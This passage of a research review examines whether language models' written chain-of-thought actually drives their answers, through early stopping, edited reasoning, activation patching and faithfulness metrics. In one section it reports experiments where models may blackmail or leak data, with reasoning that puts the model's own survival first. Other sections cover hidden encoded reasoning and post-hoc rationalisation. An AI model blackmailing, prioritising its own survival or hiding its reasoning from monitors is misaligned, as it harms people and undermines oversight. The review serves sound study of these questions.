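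Written doubt was as common after the boundary as before it, with about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences beginning with "but" in both parts. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reconsiders less when it is confident, but they compared whole responses, while Scalena and colleagues compared two parts of the same response. Both findings could hold if a model hedges more on difficult questions and keeps writing that way after its answer is fixed.

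### Corrupting the numbers on either side

Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. They picked a share of the numbers at random and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other they kept the whole reasoning and corrupted only the tail. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

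| Share of numbers changed | Text before the boundary corrupted | Text after the boundary corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the gap is partly due to the experiment's design. When the researchers corrupted the tail, the model still had an intact derivation that was enough to give the answer. When they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed the tail, where the model might have noticed the error or worked out the answer again. Keeping the tail in both conditions would have made the comparison fairer.

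At 50% corruption, the damaged tail changed the answer in 28% of runs. Nothing before the tail had changed and the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so the model must use something in the tail, though it is less clear what. The end of a mathematics solution usually repeats the result, and a model that copied the answer from there would go wrong whenever the copy was corrupted, even if it ignored every other number. A tail that only restates the answer can therefore cause errors when corrupted, even though it adds nothing new.

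Scalena and colleagues kept only responses to questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, and only if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This excludes questions the model could answer at once, where none of the reasoning might affect the answer. It also makes it nearly certain that the text before the boundary will affect the answer, since something had to change the model's answer from wrong to right.

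The filter also removes responses in which the model had the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, because the full reasoning in those responses doesn't favour the correct answer. These are among the clearest cases of late text affecting the answer, so leaving them out makes the tail look more harmless than it may be in ordinary use.

### Counting the switches

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a simpler rule. They forced an answer after every sentence and called the answer fixed after the last switch:

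t* = the last *i* for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

Qwen3-4B, the main model tested, changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The results differed widely between tasks. The table gives the range over Qwen3 models of four sizes and gpt-oss-20b at two settings of reasoning effort.

| Task | Questions where the answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last switch |
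|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a number as the answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 87–99% | 24–53% |

The models nearly always chose the same tool with no reasoning as with full reasoning, which fits the early probe readings that Esakkiraja and colleagues found for tool calls. The paper's title is misleading for mathematics, where Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once on 81% of the questions.

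The last column seems to cover only questions where the model changed its answer at least once, as the results from Scalena and colleagues do. If it also counted all the reasoning on the other questions as tail, the share for choosing a tool would be close to 100%.

Many switches were brief. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B switched answers about seven times per response, and often returned to its earlier answer within three sentences. Datta and colleagues treated these brief switches as noise and also reported results that counted a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. This stricter count cut the average from seven switches to fewer than two, and raised the share of reasoning after the last switch from 43% to 52%. Some brief switches probably come from cutting the text in awkward places. Others could be the model checking its answer by trying an alternative and rejecting it.

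They also tested three harder benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the model was right 5% of the time, yet its answer never changed on 39% of the questions. The figures were 56% and 36% for GPQA-Diamond, and 73% and 27% for AIME 2026. Of the three, the model's answer was most often fixed from the start on the benchmark where it was least accurate. An answer can stay the same because the model recalled it at once, or because the model guessed and then wrote nothing that helped.

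### Timing an answer in tokens

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* measures the moment of commitment more finely, on very simple questions. Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, or in one version whether one sum was greater than another, and to lay out its working in five lines that ended with a verdict. Before each new token, the researchers computed how likely the model would be to write each possible verdict at that point, and took the difference of the logarithms:

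δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the two verdicts' combined probability. The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which δ keeps the same sign until the verdict. The *lead* is the number of tokens from that token to the verdict.

In the three versions that asked about even numbers, the model wrote 41 to 54 tokens before its verdict, and on average it had already settled on that verdict for the last 17 to 20 of them. In the version that compared two sums, it had settled for the last 31 of 37 tokens. In eight responses to the comparison question, the model committed to a wrong verdict well before writing it.

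When the researchers repeated the experiment with stricter control of the format, the lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the questions about even numbers, and to 14 for the comparison. The layout may explain the short leads. In the main version, the fourth line states whether the total is even or odd, so a reader would know the answer before the fifth line gives the verdict. Writing the label "Verdict:" takes a few tokens. If the stricter version kept that order, its lead on the even-number questions may be little more than the tokens needed to start the last line.

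According to the paper, early commitment does not show that the later text is causally irrelevant or merely a rationalisation. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other verdict, δ moved slightly but the written answers did not flip.

### The last place anyone looks

When researchers define the fixed answer as the one after the last switch, then by definition no later text can have changed it, since the last switch would then have come later. The experiment measures how long that later text is. Scalena and colleagues partly avoid this circularity because they define their boundary by the largest jump in confidence, so they could have found later reversals.

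Early stopping can show that the first part of the reasoning was enough to produce the answer, but not that the rest could never have changed it. Suppose a model first guesses that a number is prime, then checks for divisors. A study that counts changes of answer would class the check as useful on 91, where it finds 7 × 13, and as idle on 97, which is prime, although the model does the same thing for the same reason in both cases. To find out whether a kind of step can change answers, researchers have to look at many questions, including those where it did.

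Later reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cut saved responses from five reasoning models at random points and generated eight answers from each cut. Correctness sometimes fell at later cuts by more than random variation in the answers could explain. In those cases the model would have been right if it had stopped earlier, so the later reasoning did affect the answer.

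Written reasoning can also affect how strongly the model favours an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, found that the forced answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of questions. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading candidate, and on familiar kinds of question it raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Counting how often the answer switches would miss this increase in probability whenever the leading candidate stayed the same.

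*Drop the Act* (2026) calls every step performative once forced answering can extract the correct answer. It describes this as a measure of *temporal* faithfulness, meaning whether the model goes on writing after its answer is recoverable. It separates this from the *causal* question of whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation, which the timing of the answer leaves open. Scalena and colleagues similarly warn in their limitations against concluding that text written after the answer is fixed is useless to the model, since it might adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions or matter when the answer is sampled at random.

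### Stopping without hindsight

A better test of the tail is to stop the model without seeing what it would have written next. If accuracy stays about the same, the skipped text was mostly unnecessary for getting the right answer. Boppana and colleagues did this with their probes, ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

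Keeping 97% of the accuracy is a good bargain for anyone who pays for the tokens, but the lost 3% means the skipped text had some value. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right with full reasoning would get about 87 right after stopping early. The probe may have misread the model's answer in some of the lost cases, so three in a hundred is only a rough guide to how often the text mattered.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when Qwen3-4B's answer would no longer change. Using it to stop the reasoning early could save 48% of the tokens on multiple-choice questions and lowered accuracy by 3 points, but on mathematics it saved 52% and lowered accuracy by 9 points. Stopping at random on mathematics saved 47% and lowered accuracy by 22 points, so the probe does detect something about when the answer is ready. With a similar probe, Scalena and colleagues saved 39% of gpt-oss-20b's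 tokens on mathematics while keeping 89% of its accuracy, or 26% while keeping 98%.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* shows how much hindsight can help in identifying when an answer is fixed. A simple rule stopped the model once δ had reached 2 in either direction and its sign had held for three tokens. On the questions about even numbers, the answer at that point matched the eventual one only 51% to 52% of the time, about chance, because the model often strongly favored one answer and then reversed. On the comparison question, it matched 95% of the time. Rules that the researchers tuned on other responses did much better, but mostly by waiting until the response was well under way.

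Inserting the marker that ends a model's reasoning doesn't always end it. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker partway through the reasoning of four models, then let each write its answer. Some models kept reasoning in the answer and later wrote the marker a second time. Depending on how the researchers chose the stopping point, this happened in 23% to 34% of responses from QwQ-32B and 16% to 28% from a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, but in under 3% from the other two models. In the case they examined most closely, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning by itself, and it was most common, at about 40%, when the early stop cut more than 90% of the reasoning.

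After an "early stop", a model may get the right answer because it finished its reasoning anyway. Counting only the tokens before the stop marker would then overstate the savings, and the skipped reasoning would look less necessary than it was. The strictest kind of forced answering avoids this by limiting the model to one token, which leaves no room for more reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that reasoning also continued after the stop in their tests. They also found that the remaining reasoning gave weaker support for some correct answers after an early stop, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer.

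### Difficulty or the model

Boppana and colleagues concluded that how much reasoning is performative depends on the difficulty of the question. They found that R1's performativity rate fell from 0.417 on easy questions to 0.012 on hard ones. Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model's family matters more. In their results, Gemma reached its boundary within the first quarter of its reasoning on all four tasks, while gpt-oss-20b always took much longer.

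The samples explain some of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which are the easiest ones for that model. Their four benchmarks are also all demanding, with nothing like the recall questions in MMLU. Difficulty can't have much effect in a sample missing most of the easy questions. Boppana and colleagues had only two large models from different families, so they could hardly have detected a strong effect of family, and even those two differed a good deal on the hard questions.

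The two groups also measured different things. The results from Datta and colleagues include both measures, and suggest that each group may be right about what it measured. Whether a model changed its answer depended mostly on the task. Every model changed its answer on more than two-thirds of the mathematics questions, while none did so on more than 13% of the questions about choosing a tool. How much the models wrote after the last change depended much less on the task, and the ranges for mathematics and multiple-choice questions overlap almost completely.

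Reasoning effort also affects how much a model writes after its answer is fixed. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote 25% of its mathematics reasoning after its answer last changed. At high effort it wrote 40%, and on multiple-choice questions the share rose from 36% to 47%. The questions and weights were the same at both settings, so question difficulty and model family can't explain the increase. Developers who train or instruct a model to reason for longer may get more checking and repetition after the answer, as well as more work before it.

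This fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between needing to reason in writing and tending to. A model needs the text mainly when the question is too hard for it to answer without writing. Its training and settings largely determine how long it keeps writing after it has reached an answer. A single percentage for the text written after that point mixes the two, and it would change if the researchers picked different questions or raised the effort setting.

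## Editing, deleting and replacing the written steps

When researchers cut a model's reasoning short, they learn what it would answer without the rest. To find out whether the model uses the words it has already written, they have to change those words and see whether the answer changes. Most tests of this kind derive from the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues.

### Four tests from 2023

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long. The study then altered the text in four ways. It cut the reasoning off after each sentence. It had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. It reworded the reasoning to check whether the model was hiding information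 in its choice of words. It also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the extra tokens, rather than the words, were helping the model.

In one question, 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The share with at least four is 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

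For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer at each point of the reasoning, and used the area above that curve as a score. The score ranges from 0, if the answer never changed, to 1, if it always did. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Cutting the text | Planting a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
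| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Choosing a sentence's ending (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. But the scores didn't track how much reasoning improved accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by one point on the logic questions, which had the second-highest scores, and lowered it by five points on HellaSwag, so text can evidently affect an answer without improving it. On every task, planting mistakes in the reasoning produced higher scores than cutting text from it, though some of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning afresh after each mistake.

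Rewording the text barely changed accuracy, so the model probably wasn't using a hidden code. Dots gave no gain over answering directly, but this no longer holds for newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), filler such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute over filler tokens, and that copying a model's stored states at those tokens from one question to another swaps the answers. If a recent model keeps its answer when a long row of dots replaces its reasoning, it may have worked the answer out over the dots. The single ellipsis that Cox and colleagues and Zaman and Srivastava used gives a model much less room to do this.

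Lanham and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing answers with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and so did models of any size on easier sums. This suggests that a model relies less on written reasoning when it can already do the task.

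Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in this measure. A weak model that favours one option letter regardless of the question will give the same answer with or without reasoning, so it will appear to ignore its text. When they corrected for such biases, the smallest models appeared to rely on their text more. The corrected measure also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which makes it doubtful as a measure of faithfulness. But if we only ask whether a model needs the text, we should expect a link with accuracy.

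### Why a good model might ignore an edit

The blogger nostalgebraist raised the main objection to planted mistakes in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), using an analogy. A psychologist asks someone what language most people speak in Paris, then uses a machine to take over their voice. The machine makes them say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then gives back control just before the last word of the conclusion. An honest person would say "French", and the psychologist would record that their stated reasoning had nothing to do with their answer.

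The same thing could happen with the Opera House question. If a researcher changes "Australia" to "Austria" in the reasoning and the model still answers "Canberra", it may have read the sentence, noticed the error and corrected it. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how the model treats sentences it wrote itself. nostalgebraist adds that on easy questions the text may just be a compressed report of what the model worked out in a single pass.

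The objection is right that an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning. But it does show that the model didn't need a correct sentence about Australia to reach "Canberra". An answer of "Vienna" is more informative. The model could have known the correct answer from the question, so the text must have had some influence.

Researchers have since tried two ways to avoid the objection. One is to use invented facts, so that the model can't rely on its own knowledge. The other is to tell the model that someone may have edited its reasoning and that it should follow the edited version.

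### Sentences the model would not have written

Edited text may also be so unlike the model's own writing that its reaction is weak evidence about its normal reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For comparison, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

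The inserted sentences that were borrowed or handwritten hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail or leak. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some conditions stopped the behaviour entirely. The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan in that text after 62% to 65% of the borrowed or handwritten sentences and 67% of its own. The borrowed or handwritten sentences had no visible effect about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for its own. A model often seems to respond to a sentence it didn't write at first, and then return to what it was going to do.

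Deleting a sentence has a related problem, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision to blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail kept coming back, and removing them permanently had the largest effect. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all kinds looked about equally important.

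Even when the model can't write anything new, it may find the same information elsewhere in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting or altering a single important step often made no difference, and attributes this to redundancy in the rest of the chain. These problems all make written steps look less important than they are.

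### A changed step with a known answer

Most of these tests record whether an answer changes. But an edit can change the answer by confusing the model, as Cox and colleagues found with random steering. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built puzzles in which changing one step leads to one particular new answer.

Each puzzle is a list of facts about invented words, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. Suppose the list includes "The mentor of Blick is Sorrel", "The rival of Sorrel is Tavo" and "The rival of Pindle is Mirn", and the question is who the rival of Blick's mentor is. The model has to write "Step 1: Sorrel", then "Step 2: Tavo", then the answer, Tavo. The researchers also prepare a second version of the puzzle in which Blick's mentor is Pindle. If the model's answer depends on its first step, changing that step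 from Sorrel to Pindle should change its answer to Mirn.

They wrote 50 puzzles for each length from two to six lookups, or "hops", and kept those that the model solved in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For each step, they ran the altered puzzle and saved the activations at the tokens where the model wrote "Pindle". They then pasted these, from one layer upwards, into the original run at the tokens where the model had written "Sorrel", leaving the visible word unchanged. The model then wrote its remaining steps and its answer. A step counted as load-bearing only if the model gave the predicted new answer.

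The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with the patch at layer 8 of 36 where the result depends on the layer.

| What the researchers changed | How often the model gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations at the matching fact in the prompt, before the model wrote any steps | 83% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |
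| The written word itself | 88.2% |

In a further control, the researchers pasted in a name from a different puzzle, and the model gave that name as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases. So the patch did more than make the model more likely to repeat whatever word it contained.

The 83% is meant as a ceiling, because even a change to the fact itself doesn't always carry through to the answer. Patching the written step reached about 93% of that ceiling (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give 96%). Steps that failed the test may still have affected the answer, since in up to 19% of cases it changed to something other than the predicted one, which the strict criterion doesn't count.

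The last row comes from the traditional test, in which the researchers used the same puzzles but replaced the word in the text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, by 11 points overall and by 20 points on the two-hop puzzles. They recommend treating the results of text edits as upper bounds.

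But patching may understate the share of steps that the answer depends on. Editing the word changes it at every layer, whereas patching at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can read it. The text edit's effect exceeded the supposed ceiling for patching, so at least some of the gap must come from the limits of patching. The true share on this task is probably somewhere between the two figures.

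Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every puzzle length, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. The researchers take this to mean that a weaker model's written steps become decorative as problems get harder, the reverse of Jia and Mu's finding that models follow corrupted steps more often on tasks that are harder for them. But text edits also worked much less often for the small model on long puzzles, where their success rate was only 9 to 19 points above the patching rate. A small model that follows the changed step still has to get several unfamiliar lookups right to reach the predicted answer. If it gets one wrong, the test counts the step as not load-bearing. The fall may therefore come from the model making more mistakes on long chains. It is also based on only 120 puzzles that were usable across all five lengths.

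This is the clearest evidence that a model can depend on its written steps, but the task is narrow. The model only looks up one fact after another, in a format that requires it to write every step. The study also covers only two small models from one family. The result might be very different for a question that a model can answer from memory, like the one about the Opera House.

### Rubrics, checklists and code

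In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea on more practical tasks. In one, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of six to eight true-or-false items, each worth some points, and then gives the total. If the researchers flip an item, only one new grade is correct. In the others, the model checks a claim by answering sub-questions, checks a statement against a table by writing a query, or predicts a short program's output by writing out each variable's value as the program runs.

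They tested 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters. They measured how often a model's answer agreed with its own rubric, query or trace, and how often it agreed both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate averaged around 18 to 23 points lower. The table shows the gap for two tasks and four sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning mode off.

| Model | Chemistry rubric: before the edit | Before and after | Program trace: before the edit | Before and after |
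|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

The larger models mostly followed the edited rubric. With code, the largest model's answer matched its own trace about three-quarters of the time, but usually stopped matching when the researchers changed a value in the trace. This is probably because the program is still in the prompt, and a model that is good at code can run it again from there. The chemistry models had no such alternative, since they gave the right grade only 27% of the time without a rubric.

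nostalgebraist's honest subject may explain this result too, since a model that can work out what the program does can also detect that the edited trace is wrong. Somov and colleagues tested this by telling two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the structured text and that they should trust it over everything else. With that instruction, Qwen3 8B's score for agreeing with the text before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% on the rubrics, stayed at 30% on code, and fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. The Llama model's results were just as mixed. A lack of permission to follow the edit doesn't seem to explain these models' behavior, though nobody has run the same test on the 235B model, which had the widest gap on code.

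A second result also seems to count against the objection. If models did not follow edits because they detected the errors in them, they should have followed corrections more often than planted mistakes. In most cases they followed the planted mistakes more often. But the researchers could correct a rubric only when the model had filled it in wrongly. This probably happened more on difficult questions, where the model may also have had trouble working out the grade.

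Finally, Somov and colleagues had the model pass its rubric or trace to an outside tool that calculated the answer. This cut the gap to below three points in most cases. They read this partly as evidence that models had failed to follow edits because the calculation was hard. That can't fully explain the results on code, where the models best at tracing programs followed edits no better than the weakest one. The tool also makes the answer depend on the text by design, since the model only has to copy the edited structure into the call. This is a good solution for someone who wants corrections to a model's rubric to change its answer, but it doesn't show how a model uses the text when it works out the answer itself.

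### An audit that finds almost nothing

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, come to a much more negative conclusion. They compared a prompt that contains reasoning with one that doesn't. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They did the same at randomly chosen other tokens as a control. If D is the fall from patching the reasoning and C the fall from the control, their index for a layer is

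index = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

and they set it to zero when both falls are tiny. If patching the reasoning costs 0.6 and the control costs 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the index averaged over layers was at most 0.12 for any of the 11 listed models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that Qwen3-4B's answer depended on about three-quarters of its written steps.

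The two studies tested very different text. For the yes-or-no questions, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used facts and sub-questions from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step", so the model hadn't written any of the reasoning. On a second dataset, about common misconceptions, they treated that phrase alone as the reasoning. They report that models bypassed their reasoning almost completely on this dataset, but the prompt didn't contain any.

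A low average can also hide a real effect. A model may move information from the text to other tokens in its first few layers, after which patching the original tokens does nothing. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane saw this in Qwen3-4B, where their patches had lost their effect by layer 20. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues themselves warn that a low index need not mean a complete bypass. Their figures also need some caution, because the values for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, two unrelated models, are identical in every column.

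Their results on grade-school mathematics are more believable, because the text was a proper worked solution. For the chatbot DialoGPT-large, the index ranged from 0 on five of the 20 problems to 0.87, and tended to be higher on problems that needed more calculation. Twenty problems and one outdated model are not enough to establish this pattern, but Lanham and colleagues found it too.

### Corrupting steps after the answer appears

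Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied the models' own reasoning on seven benchmarks. After each step, they used a lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the activations, and counted the model as committed once it passed 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models, commitment and text matched on 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches (58.0%), the probability hardly moved. Li and colleagues call these steps confabulated, but they use the word only for this pattern over time and say that such steps might do something their measure misses.

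To find out whether the model used these steps, they ran two experiments. In the first, they cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and made the model answer, then did the same at other steps of the same response. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher when they cut at the confabulated step than at a nearby one, and 7.8 points higher than at a random one. They take this as evidence that the model didn't need the text after the confabulated step.

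However, when a response had several confabulated steps, they chose the one where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability. Cutting there should give more right answers whatever effect the later text has. They also compared one cut with another instead of with the full reasoning, so the result doesn't show that nothing is lost by stopping there. Cutting at these steps helped by about eight points on two sets of logic puzzles, made no difference on competition mathematics or graduate-level science, and seemed to hurt slightly on PrOntoQA, a set of formal deductions.

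The second experiment is more convincing. In 1,733 cases, it replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different response and left the rest of the reasoning intact. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered accuracy by about two points. On PrOntoQA, replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by nearly nine points, so accuracy does depend on some steps that leave the lens reading unchanged.

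A fall of two points is also small for a random step, and far below the 88% of answers that followed a text edit in the lookup puzzles. The difference comes mostly from the text around the edit. In the puzzles, each step appears once, and the model has to rewrite everything after it. Li and colleagues left the rest of the reasoning in place, including any later line that repeated the result, so the model could often recover the answer from there. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers throughout the end of the reasoning, the model had less intact text to recover the answer from, and the answer changed much more often.

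Results on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, also raise doubts about the lens. Models answer almost none of its questions correctly without reasoning and more than 94% with it. Yet in one response that Li and colleagues present, the lens shows a 32-billion-parameter model committed to the answer at the first step. It would be strange for the model to have already finished the task and still need to write. The lens may instead be detecting a weak leaning towards the correct answer, and the model may need the text to turn that leaning into a final answer.

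### A model trained to justify a given answer

The researchers in all these studies have to guess what kind of reasoning they are looking at. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, avoided guessing by training OLMo-3-7B-Think to reason in a known way. They used three puzzles, such as finding the largest island of 1s in a grid, which a similar model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it. To create a model that reasons post hoc, they put the correct answer in the prompt of 5,000 examples and trained the model to write out a full solution anyway. They trained a second model to write its reasoning in a code, and a third to write about an unrelated puzzle before answering.

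They then compared the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning (*p*) with the probability after a change to it (*q*), using one formula for all three of their measures, apart from the sign:

score = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

To measure *necessity*, the researchers remove the reasoning. If the answer's probability is 0.9 with the text and 0.1 without it, the score is 0.91. If the text makes no difference, the score is 0. To measure *paraphrasability*, they have another model reword the text. To measure *substantivity*, they replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated puzzle.

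Only necessity detected the post-hoc model. The model's necessity scores moved steadily further from the original model's during training. It is unclear what the other two measures should show in this case, because a model that doesn't need its text might or might not be disturbed when odd text replaces it. Paraphrasability detected the model with coded reasoning, and substantivity detected the one with unrelated reasoning.

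The test is easier than it sounds because the answer stays in the prompt when the researchers remove the reasoning. A model that has learned to copy that answer will almost certainly score near zero on necessity. This is a good check that the measure works, but a model that settles on an answer in its own activations may behave differently. Necessity also can't rule out overdetermination, because the post-hoc model wrote correct solutions that might well have been enough without the answer in the prompt.

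The formula can give a high score to a small change when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If removing the text lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is 0.67, while a larger fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores only 0.14. Anyone applying the measure to easy questions, where models are usually confident, could therefore conclude that the text was necessary when it made very little difference. Liu and colleagues also point out that removing the reasoning may push some models further from their usual behaviour than others, which would inflate those models' scores.

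Models that haven't been trained to misbehave are harder to classify. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared measures based on models' behaviour with human judgements of whether a chain of thought was faithful. When the model's answer was correct, the measures separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning weakly, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. When it was wrong, none did detectably better than chance. Of the reasoning that people had marked unfaithful, 69% came with wrong answers, and guessing that reasoning was unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70, as good as any of the measures. A language model that judged the reasoning did better, at 0.78. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, because people can't see a model's activations either.

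## Written reasoning as a partial report of parallel computation

To check whether a written step describes something the model computed, researchers need a map of the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such maps for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas, or numbers that end in 9. An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another, from the words of the prompt to the next token. Because the graph describes the substitute, not Claude itself, the researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

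### Several routes to one answer

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". The attribution graph for this answer contains two routes that operate in the same forward pass. In the two-step route, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" produces "Austin". The other route connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento", so the two-step route does influence the output.

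Lindsey and colleagues found several routes at work on almost every prompt they investigated, and call this "the rule, not the exception". But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those.

If Claude wrote "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before answering, it would describe one route to the answer and leave out the other, the direct association between Dallas and Austin. Some loss is unavoidable because each pass through the model outputs a single token, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits. The model also learned from the writing of people who had no reason to mention that the two names often appear together.

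This is another case of overdetermination. If someone deletes the sentence about Texas, the model will probably still answer "Austin", even though the sentence correctly described a route the model used.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found parallel routes in a model as it wrote its reasoning. They gave Llama-2 7B, now an old model, puzzles about invented creatures. In one, the model had to work out whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. It wrote its reasoning in ten fixed steps, and at each step it decided what to write next, copied a fact, or combined two facts into a new one. For each step, the researchers looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that put the next word into the output, and traced where those heads had found it.

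Several attention heads supplied the same word at once. Some read it from the question, some from the reasoning the model had already written, and others from the worked examples at the top of the prompt, where the same invented word played a different role. When the model combined two facts, some heads drew on its earlier reasoning, but when it copied a fact, they drew on the question.

Jia and Mu, and the survey by Pan and colleagues, describe this as a model solving the problem by a shortcut while also following the steps. The traces show that each next word has several sources, but they don't show two complete solutions. Dutta and colleagues also left out the parts of each layer where models are thought to store most of their factual knowledge. That would matter more for a question about a real place like Dallas than for one about invented creatures like lempuses.

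### What takes over when a route is gone

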